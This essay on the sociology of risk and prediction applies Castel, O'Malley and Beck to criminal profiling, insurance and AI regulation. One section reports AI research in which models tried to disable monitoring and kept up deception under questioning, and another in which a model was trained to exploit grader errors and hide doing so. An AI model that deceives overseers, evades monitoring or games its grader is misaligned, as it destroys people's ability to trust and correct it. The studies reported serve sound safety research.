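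The amount of arithmetic required held the method back for a time. In a study of young offenders in 1955, Hermann Mannheim and Leslie Wilkins found 60 significant correlations. Calculating the more than 1,200 further coefficients needed to see how these overlapped was well beyond their budget. Pratt argues that actuarial methods spread only after the early 1970s, when computers made the calculations easy and researchers had lost faith in psychiatrists' predictions of violence. The timing fits Castel's account, but Burgess's scale shows that people had thought of replacing clinical judgment with a sum half a century before GAMIN.

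Pratt's main objection to the idea of a shift is that legislatures kept laws against dangerous people even though courts seldom used them. Under an English act of 1908, a court could order preventive detention for someone with three convictions since the age of 16 who had persistently led a dishonest or criminal life. Judges imposed it only 325 times between 1928 and 1945, and only 7 of those cases were for crimes of violence. New Zealand's courts declared just 605 people habitual criminals in forty years. From the 1970s, legislatures revived and extended such laws. The United States adopted laws against "sexual predators" and "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders.

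The concept of dangerousness survived the turn to risk. According to Pratt, the main change was in how authorities measured it. They first counted a person's past crimes and later asked what the protection of the public required. From the 1970s they tried to predict future crimes, and statistical tables seemed to offer a method. By 1988, according to one reviewer, researchers had replaced dangerousness, a supposed attribute of a person, with an explicitly statistical risk of violence. Legislators kept the concept of dangerousness, however, and courts continued to use clinical diagnosis alongside the law. Statistical prediction made most of its progress in parole decisions.

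Pratt and the new penologists agree that actuarial methods serve to identify and contain offenders, not to change them. In a 2005 article, the Canadian criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat found otherwise. Early scales relied on facts a prisoner could not change, such as age at first conviction, but newer ones added factors that treatment might alter, including drug use, unemployment, attitudes and friends. A high score on one of these leads to a course or a therapy group, and staff can score the prisoner again afterwards. Hannah-Moffat did not think this simply benefited prisoners, because staff came to treat a need as important if it predicted crime and could overlook a prisoner's other troubles.

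Other research in Canada reaches similar conclusions. Chantraine and Cauchie, in *Risque(s) et gouvernementalité*, describe "criminogenic risks" as the basis of psychological and social assessments of inmates in Canadian penitentiaries. Dufresne and Goupil, in *Technologies du risque et technologies de soi*, use Castel's work to study the label "youth at risk" in Quebec, and connect the label with schools of psychology that encourage people to work on themselves.

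Castel also described this kind of psychological work, but he placed it at the opposite end of the range from profiling. In 1981 he wrote that the state managed troublesome groups through profiles, while other people went to therapists to develop their "potential". By 2011 he thought the two approaches might complement each other. Staff in Canadian prisons apply both to the same person, using his score to decide which part of himself he should work on. Castel seems to have been right that officials would use risk factors much more widely, but wrong in so far as he expected them to give up on the individual.

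### AI systems that score people

Software that predicts reoffending continues what Burgess began. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider defendants' scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court also drew a distinction like Castel's between risk factors and dangerous people by requiring a written warning that the program relies on group data, and so can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

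The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is stricter on this point. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits the sale or use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on an assessment of the person's personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody. The Act's preamble says that characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car should not be enough on their own for such a prediction.

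The article covers both methods that Castel distinguished, banning systems that add up risk factors and systems that claim to detect a criminal personality. It exempts systems that help a human assess a person's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The police therefore need evidence of something that has happened. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't cover software that forecasts where burglaries are likely.

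The ban's weak point is the word "solely". The same word appeared in the French law of 1978 and is the reason GAMIN passed that part of CNIL's examination. A police force that combines a profile with other relevant evidence about the person may escape the ban, although its system will usually have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems. How much protection people get from the word depends on what the human reviewer knows. A doctor in a French health service could examine the child and disregard the sheet, but an officer who has only the file and the score has much less reason to disagree with the score.

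### Classing models by the size of their training

The AI Act also sorts AI models by their characteristics. One category is general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and can spread widely through the products that depend on the model.

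It is hard to establish that a model has such capabilities, so the legislators added a presumption. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes them when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train the model. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total as

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the figure is 1.02 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. The additional data may make very little difference to what the model can do.

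A developer can work out before training starts whether its model will meet the threshold. It has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. The duty can therefore begin before the model exists, much as the interventions Castel described could begin before anyone had seen the person concerned.

The Commission can also place a model in this class when its training falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act tells it what to consider:

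- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of capability, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
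- the number of registered end users

This list is as mixed as the one that troubled CNIL. It includes facts about how a company built a model, test results and sales figures. Burgess counted each of his characteristics equally and the Gluecks weighted theirs, but Annex XIII has no rule for combining the criteria, so the Commission has to use its judgment.

A model in this class goes onto what Castel calls a special track. Its developer must evaluate it, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. This allows the individual case to be considered, much as the visit to the family did under GAMIN.

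The comparison with Castel has limits. A risk factor in the strict sense has a statistical association with a harm, and Burgess could check the characteristics he used against the records of people who had broken parole. The legislators had no such record for large AI models. Training computation is a rough sign of capability, and its connection with harm is disputed. Developers also find ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less informative over time, and the Act lets the Commission change it. The moral objection to profiling doesn't apply to models either. A family that gets an unnecessary visit has a real grievance, but a misclassified model loses nothing, and any harm from the mistake falls on its developer or the public.

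### Looking for hidden goals in one model

Other AI researchers study whether a particular model is inclined to deceive people or pursue a hidden goal, which is much closer to the old search for dangerousness. In December 2024 the British organization Apollo Research published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Its researchers gave six models a goal and put them in simulated workplaces, where a model might find files showing that its developers planned to replace or monitor it. Five of the six schemed in at least one situation, for instance by trying to disable the monitoring. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 after it had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers.

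Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried something more like a blind diagnosis in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers, and to keep quiet about doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

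These researchers face several of the asylum doctors' problems. They are looking for a disposition, and good behaviour so far doesn't rule it out. The subject may also hide it during an interview. In the Anthropic experiment somebody had planted the objective and so knew the right answer, but nobody has that answer for an ordinary model. The vocabulary has also reached European regulation. A voluntary code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, lists a model's "propensities" among possible sources of systemic risk. One of these propensities is a harmful resistance to having its goals changed.

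Researchers can reduce the psychiatrists' problem but not remove it. Unlike a psychiatrist with a patient, they can copy a model, put it in the same situation a thousand times and count what it does, which turns a disposition into something like a rate. If they see no deception in 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate in trials of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. But for a model that carries out a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 3,000 cases of deception daily. The figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use if the model can recognize a test and behaves better during it.

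In European law the two methods work together. A model comes to the Commission's attention because of the amount of computation used to train it, and the Act then requires its developer to examine that particular model. In GAMIN, too, a computer selected children before a doctor saw them. An official can check the amount of computation without understanding much about the model, but needs specialists to find out whether it deceives people. On that question practitioners have kept more authority than Castel expected, although many of them work for the company whose model they are examining.

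## O'Malley on foresight, prudence and making AI developers responsible

Pat O'Malley's work helps explain how governments leave private actors to manage a public danger, as they largely have with the testing of AI models. He argued that the politics of risk techniques depend on who applies them, and that governments also use an older technique, the duty to look ahead, which needs no statistics.

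### Prudentialism

In *Risk, power and crime prevention*, O'Malley (1992) argued that the place and form of actuarial methods depend mostly on the fortunes of the political programmes that adopt them. He rejected some scholars' view that these methods spread because they are efficient, since it is usually cheaper to light a car park than to reform car thieves. Conservative governments had recently cut back or altered many risk-based programmes and expanded punishment and discipline, which is the opposite of what one would expect if efficiency were the cause.

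Suppose burglars break into 5 in 100 houses in a district each year. A government could use this rate to plan a compensation fund, with every household sharing the cost through taxes, much as in Ewald's social insurance. It could instead publish the same rate, advise residents to fit locks and buy insurance, and leave anyone who did neither to bear the loss. O'Malley called this second approach prudentialism, meaning government that expects people or firms to foresee and provide for their own risks. Its supporters hope it will make people more careful, but it is harder on tenants who can't afford insurance.

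O'Malley's main example was situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing places and products. Its planners assume that many people will steal if it is easy enough, so they focus on whoever made theft easy and take little interest in the offender's childhood or character.

The claim that risk techniques are politically neutral is probably a little too strong. Prudentialism is much easier to put into practice when an insurer can set a separate premium for each house than when it knows only the average risk for a town. But O'Malley's argument depends only on the weaker claim that one technique can serve opposed programmes, as the burglary rate does.

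### Reasonable foresight

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) wrote of a "disposition to look forward" and the "yoke of foresight". O'Malley (2013), in *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society*, treats the duty of foresight as a basic technique of liberal government. People had to imagine what their actions might lead to and estimate the consequences from ordinary experience. For the poor, this meant hard work, thrift and saving for hard times. Bentham's other model was the entrepreneur, who looks ahead for opportunities. O'Malley notes that in the nineteenth century nobody expected the masses to imitate the entrepreneur, because those who failed might become a burden on the community.

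In *Risk, Uncertainty and Government* (2004), O'Malley presents risk and uncertainty as complementary ways of governing. Insurance governs harm through calculation, and the law governs it through "reasonable foresight", which English judges defined in the 1850s. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court held that someone who breaks a contract is liable only for losses that follow naturally from the breach, or that both sides could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. The carrier therefore didn't have to pay for the mill's lost profits.

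*Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856) was a negligence case. The plugs on the company's water mains had worked for about 25 years when an exceptionally severe frost damaged one of them, and water flooded Blyth's house. The judges found the company not negligent because it had guarded against the frosts that experience would lead a reasonable person to expect. They relied on common experience of past winters, without using a table or working out how often such a frost occurs.

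The American judge Learned Hand later expressed negligence as an inequality, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If an accident would cost $1 billion and a safeguard costs $10 million, the defendant should pay for the safeguard once the probability that it would prevent the accident exceeds 1 per cent. This looks like an insurer's sum, but courts rarely have a figure for *P*. They usually have to judge it, like Knight's manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works.

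### Responsibilization and shop theft

A government can also persuade people to take on a duty of foresight they had left to the police. David Garland, a criminologist then at Edinburgh, named this the "responsibilization strategy" in *The Limits of the Sovereign State* (1996). He was writing about Britain, where high crime rates had become normal and officials had begun to admit that the police and courts could not control crime alone. He drew on O'Malley, citing the 1992 article and an unpublished paper on how police policy was shifting responsibility for prevention to individuals and the market.

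Shop theft shows how the strategy works. Researchers in 1980 had recommended first identifying the people or organizations able to reduce opportunities for crime, then asking whether they had a responsibility to do so and whether anyone could enforce it. Shopkeepers are an obvious choice because they decide how to display their goods and whom to employ. Officials showed retailers figures on the fear of crime and its effect on trade, hoping that self-interest would lead them to improve security. A more forceful proposal was to make shops pay for prosecuting thieves who stole from them. A shop that left expensive goods by the door would then bear more of the cost.

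Garland denied that the state was simply offloading its work. The police and courts grew over the same period, while central government took on the new job of coordinating everyone else. He thought the strategy left the state more powerful where it succeeded. But he was cautious about how often it succeeded, and noted that politicians' commitment to Neighbourhood Watch, in which residents look out for burglars, far exceeded its results.

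### How a frontier safety framework works

The US federal government has recently taken a similar line on AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, left safety to the developers and described public fears as "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, September 2026). Later that month the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

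Their main instrument for doing so is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company names a capability that could cause a disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for how much help would be too much. It then tests each new model against the threshold, prepares safeguards for models that reach it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The frameworks of three leading developers follow roughly this sequence.

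| Framework | Lower threshold for biological weapons | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making known types of weapon | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological threats | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
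| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Company governance bodies, after a review of the safety case |

Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one test, it gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, including automatic filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

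The scores are real measurements of the quality of written plans, but nobody knows how to convert them into a yearly rate of attacks. That rate also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what else stops them and how often a good plan fails in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" recalls the insurer's pure premium, but DeepMind has no record of AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate the probability.

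Anthropic's policy also has a higher threshold, for help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, but in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgment but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. This is a serious weakness in a method that depends on foresight, since the higher threshold concerns weapons that nobody has yet made.

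O'Malley discusses the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which blamed a failure of imagination and recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing imagination". One method that followed was enactment, in which planners who lack an archive of past events act out a possible one, using a model of the threat and a list of what is vulnerable to it. The two-day test of Claude Opus 4 was an exercise of this kind. O'Malley also points out that planners cannot prepare for every threat they can imagine, but any threat they discard might be the one that happens. OpenAI responds to this problem by giving full treatment only to capabilities whose harms meet five criteria, one of which is that the harms are measurable. That makes the work manageable, but a danger can be serious before anyone knows how to measure it.

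A company can also relax rules it wrote for itself. Anthropic's 2026 version dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Both companies can reasonably argue that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on, but each company's prudence then depends partly on that of its competitors.

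### What counts as a catastrophic risk in California

California law now requires some AI developers to publish these frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy paper from June 2026, described safety frameworks and reports on new models as already required by California and New York law.

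SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
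- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

In Hand's terms, the legislators set a minimum for the size of the harm, *L*, but gave no figure for its probability, *P*. A 1 in 10 chance of an attack and a 1 in 10,000 chance might both be foreseeable, and someone would have to decide when a chance becomes too remote to be "material". The definition would not satisfy Ewald, who wanted a table of similar events. It belongs with the tests of foresight in the cases of the Birmingham frost and the late mill shaft, even though the legislators used the word "risk".

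The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If a model helped 1,000 criminals steal $2 million each in separate frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but none of the frauds would count as a catastrophe. Insurers would find such losses easier to handle than one enormous loss, because they can count them. The legislators chose to focus on the kind of event least likely to have statistics.

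Foreseeability is also more awkward here than it was for the Birmingham company, which could point to 25 winters of experience. An AI developer relies mainly on its own scenarios and tests. Once it has published a scenario, it can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen it, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to consider fewer scenarios. SB 53 limits this incentive by requiring large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and set thresholds, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

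Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report what it must, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The law does not make a developer pay for a catastrophe itself. The developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 keeps the language of foresight but attaches it to the much lighter duty of publishing a plan and following it.

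### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for heavier duties on AI developers. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He published his fullest list of proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and compares the opposite view to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His argument is close to Bentham's position, because people can have a duty to foresee a danger that depends on conduct.

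Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposals at length. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A company would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without humans understanding the process.

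Amodei also wants to keep negligence law. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that developers should be responsible for harm when they fail to exercise "reasonable care", and that obeying an AI statute should not protect them from negligence claims. He thinks liability is not enough by itself. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

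Other critics find the plan too weak. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, testing and evaluators, but he and his colleagues want to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China. They estimate, using a model, that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on generous assumptions, though Lifland stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

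### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks objects from the other direction, calling the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

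The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million spends 40 per cent. Anthropic also has a plausible motive. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating, it needs to keep its place in what is effectively an oligopoly. Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for thinking no rules are needed, but does not want to leave their design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

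Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has been accused of hype and regulatory capture for supporting regulation, and that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". The content of his proposals is a better defence. A government that could block training would have more power over Anthropic than over almost any start-up. A company that wanted favourable rules would probably also ask for protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, and Amodei argues against both.

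Legislators can deal with much of the fixed-cost problem through exemptions. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so $20 million would be at most 4 per cent of their revenue. Amodei's proposals likewise concern frontier models and the companies that make them, and most of the custom models Sacks has in mind would presumably fall outside such a law. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting these models may leave a real danger unregulated, while including them would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

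Sacks has identified a motive and a mechanism for capture, but whether it has occurred depends on what legislators eventually pass, and Congress has not yet passed a relevant statute. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill.

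### Does responsibilization describe AI developers?

Studies of prudentialism and responsibilization often concern households, victims of crime and the poor, but power alone does not rule out applying these ideas to some of the most powerful companies in the world. Garland included car manufacturers and retail firms among those whom the British government tried to make responsible, and car makers in the 1980s had power too.

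The order of events is a bigger problem, because in Garland's account officials identify someone who could prevent a harm and then persuade them to act. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before any law required one. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California's legislators then turned what these companies were already doing into a general duty. By taking on the responsibility themselves, the companies had largely decided what it would consist of. They had more influence over it than retailers ever had over what the Home Office meant by crime prevention.

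Prudentialism fits AI developers worse still, because it relies on people suffering for their own carelessness. Someone who leaves a door unlocked risks losing his own television, but if a developer's safeguards fail and a terrorist makes a weapon, most of the victims will have had no say in the safeguards. Self-interest gives the developer too little reason to be careful, unless courts or liability insurers can make the developer bear the cost. Negligence law was developed to deal with harm to other people, so O'Malley's work on reasonable foresight is a better guide to AI developers than his work on prudentialism.

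Amodei's proposals would reverse part of the process that Garland described. Developers would still have to assess their models, but a public agency would make the final decision on whether a risk is acceptable. Sacks would leave that decision with the companies. The agency would need enough expertise to challenge the developers' own tests, and most people with that expertise now work for the developers.

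## Beck's claim that modern catastrophes escape calculation, and the replies of Dean and O'Malley

In *Risk Society* (1986), Ulrich Beck argued that industry had begun to produce hazards too large and too obscure for anyone to calculate or insure. He thought governments were therefore falling back on foresight without statistics, which O'Malley regards as an ordinary way of governing. Mitchell Dean replied that an incalculable risk is a contradiction in terms, and O'Malley replied that insurers had never relied on statistics as much as Beck supposed.

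### What insurance did for industrial society

Beck's history builds on that of Ewald, whom he cites for the idea that industrial society found ways to make the unpredictable predictable. Factories and railways injured many people, but the injuries were common enough to count and small enough to pay for. Chantraine and Cauchie summarize Beck as arguing that private and public insurance therefore helped win consent for technical progress. In his view, it also encouraged industry to take larger risks, since victims could expect some compensation.

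They list four supports of this arrangement: compensation, limitation, security and calculation. Money could make up for a lost wage. An accident lasted a limited time and harmed a limited number of people. People could plan for the aftermath and use past accidents to estimate the rate of future ones. Beck argued that nuclear and chemical hazards remove all four. He later added genetic engineering, climate change, financial crises and terrorism to these hazards.

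### Hazards with no limits and no clear culprit

In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne*, an essay on the aftermath of Chernobyl, Beck (1987) argued that nobody in West Germany would have noticed anything if the weather services had failed, the media had kept silent and the experts had not quarrelled. A contaminated lettuce looked as green and crisp as any other. People had to learn about the danger from institutions, and the authorities could officially reduce it by raising the permitted level of contamination.

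Beck (2006) explains in *Living in the world risk society* that such hazards have no clear limits in space or time. Greenhouse gases cross borders, and nuclear waste lasts so long that nobody can say reliably what harm it will do. Long chains of cause and effect also make it hard to find a culprit. Beck (2000), in *Retorno a la teoría de la «sociedad del riesgo»*, gives the example of mad cow disease. Some of the Britons who died of its human form had been vegetarians in their last years, so they must have been infected before they gave up meat, and nobody could tell their families which meal, farm or feed company was to blame.

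Radiation shows why compensation is difficult. Suppose a reactor accident gives 100 million people an extra 1 in 10,000 chance each of dying from cancer. About 10,000 of them will die because of the accident. But if 20 million of them would have died of cancer anyway, the accident adds only 1 cancer death to every 2,000, which is far less than the ordinary variation between regions and decades. No patient can show that the accident caused his illness. Beck wrote that such effects appear only in disputes over statistical significance, or stay hidden among individual cases.

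A hazard may also be missing from the calculation altogether. In 1974, about forty-five years after the discovery of CFCs, the chemists Rowland and Molina suggested that these coolants destroy the ozone layer. An engineer in 1930 could have estimated how often a refrigerator would leak, but he would not have thought to consider damage to the stratosphere.

Beck distrusted even the calculations that experts had made. Engineers can offer only probable safety, he wrote after Chernobyl, and their figures would remain true if another three or four nuclear power stations blew up. This is an exaggeration, as a simple example shows. Suppose 400 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year. The expected number of accidents in ten years is

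400 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.4

The chance of two or more disasters in the decade is about 6 per cent, so the engineers could plausibly call them bad luck. The chance of four or more is less than 0.1 per cent, and hardly anyone would still believe the estimate after that. People can therefore test the estimate only after several disasters, whereas a fund that insures 10,000 workers can test its accident rate in a single ordinary year.

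### Private insurers as witnesses

Beck used the decisions of private insurers to tell where calculable hazards end. In 2000 he observed that technicians say there is no risk, while insurers refuse cover because the risk is too high. Insurers are more credible because they would have to pay. Beck thought this put them in a "natural coalition" with potential victims. Aradau and van Munster quote his statement that a risk society "balances its way along beyond the limits of insurability".

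Beck's criterion, whether insurers offer cover, is unusually concrete for such a broad theory because anyone can check it. But insurers can misjudge a hazard, as they did with asbestos, one of Beck's own examples. Its use grew during the Second World War because it was cheap, effective and durable, and manufacturers ignored the medical evidence against it. The diseases appeared many years after exposure, and the insurance market Lloyd's of London had to pay claims on old policies that its members had sold to asbestos companies without understanding the risk.

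Private insurers cover nuclear power stations up to a limit and refuse only the part of the loss above it. In most countries, the law also caps what the operator has to pay. Beck put his claim more exactly in a 2009 article, *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, when he wrote that the new threats are "no longer insurable in their ultimate effects".

### Dean's reply

Dean's chapter *Risk, calculable and incalculable*, published in a 1999 collection edited by the sociologist Deborah Lupton, begins with Ewald's statement that nothing is a risk in itself. If risk is a way of ordering reality so that people can calculate and govern it, then an event that nobody has put into calculable form is not yet a risk. It may be a terrible danger, but calling it an "incalculable risk" is a contradiction. Dean adds that it makes even less sense to contrast a society whose risks were largely calculable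 with a later one whose risks are not.

He also thought that researchers should look at the purposes and institutions for which people calculate risk. Insurance is only one form of calculation. An insurer works out a rate of loss and a sum of money. An epidemiologist works out rates of illness or death in a population, as Bernoulli did for smallpox, usually to prevent cases rather than pay for them. In case management, a professional such as a social worker or psychiatric nurse uses interviews, observation and files to decide whether a particular person is "at risk", and may put that person in a high-risk category without using any frequency.

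No insurer had priced the Chernobyl accident, but epidemiologists later counted thousands of additional thyroid cancers among people who were exposed to it as children. The estimate of 10,000 deaths among 100 million people is a similar kind of calculation. Officials can use such figures to decide who should stop drinking local milk or who needs regular examinations. The harm from a catastrophe can therefore still be calculated when insurers refuse to cover it, contrary to what Beck tended to assume.

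But Beck could avoid the contradiction by saying that some *hazards* resist every attempt to turn them into risks. Dean's definition gives no reason to disagree with that. Ewald leaves room for it in the narrower version of his claim, which depends on what the techniques of insurance can handle.

Beck was also less of a naive realist than the objection suggests. "There is no ontology of risk," he wrote in 2009, and he described risks as conflicts between people who make decisions and people who have to live with the results. But the political scientists Aradau and van Munster criticize his position in *Governing terrorism through risk* (2007). They quote his statement that he is "both a realist and constructivist", and take it to mean that he treats the hazards as given and thinks culture affects only which of them people worry about.

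Dean's objection to Beck's history does not depend on a definition. Nineteenth-century governments faced cholera, wars and financial panics that nobody could price, while insurers today price millions of car accidents. Beck accepts that people assess the risk of road accidents from experience, so he needs to show that incalculable hazards have become typical. Mythen (2005) argues in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* that he does not. In Mythen's view, Beck lumps together nuclear accidents, genetic technology and environmental damage, slides from calculable risks to hypothetical dangers, and treats the worst imaginable accident as the model for all others. This criticism seems right, and Beck's claim is much more convincing about particular hazards than about a whole period of history.

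### How insurers manage without tables

O'Malley rejects the assumption that people without statistics have virtually no useful way to calculate. He writes that Beck, like most social scientists, assumes that insurance relies entirely on large archives of data and the law of large numbers. But fire insurers traded profitably and with considerable stability without actuarial tables well into the twentieth century. Some insurers in small or local markets still don't use them, even for life insurance. Where tables exist, actuaries frequently use them to guide business decisions but not to determine them.

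An insurer can do this because a rough guess is often good enough. Suppose an underwriter covers 10,000 houses worth £1,000 each and guesses, after looking at similar buildings, that about 1 in 100 will burn down in a year. He charges £20 per house, twice the £10 he expects to pay in claims. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, claims come to £15 per house and he still makes money. If it is 2.5 per cent, he loses £5 per house, or £50,000 in all, and raises his prices the next year. He can also limit how many houses he insures in one street. The safety margin and the yearly price correction largely make up for the lack of a statistical table.

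Beck quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead. These examples support O'Malley's argument at least as well as Beck's, because mining companies and banks have always made long-term commitments that depend on copper prices and interest rates. They use judgment and try to limit what they can lose.

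The fire underwriter's method works less well for rare disasters. Suppose an insurer of ten reactors puts the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year when it is really 1 in 1,000. He has about a 67 per cent chance of going forty years without an accident (0.999^400 ≈ 0.67), and during that time he will probably think he is doing well. When the accident comes, it may bankrupt him before he can change his prices. O'Malley is right that insurers do not need tables, but the fire insurers he describes could learn from a steady supply of small losses.

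If insurers will cover fires and lives on little more than experience, as his history suggests, a lack of statistics can't be the whole reason they refuse to cover a hazard. They may be worried about the size of the loss, or about many losses at once. In a way this makes their refusal more informative than Beck thought, although it is no longer evidence that the hazard is incalculable.

### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

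The attacks of 11 September 2001 let scholars see how insurers behave when a hazard suddenly looks catastrophic. Before then, American insurers did not explicitly consider terrorism when they priced commercial policies, even after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. According to the Cato Institute (2005), past losses had been small and largely uncorrelated, so businesses got the cover essentially free. *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012) reports that after the attacks the price rose from almost zero to a very high level and purchases fell sharply. It describes this as hard to reconcile with the economic theory of insurance, in which cautious customers and willing sellers should be able to agree on a price.

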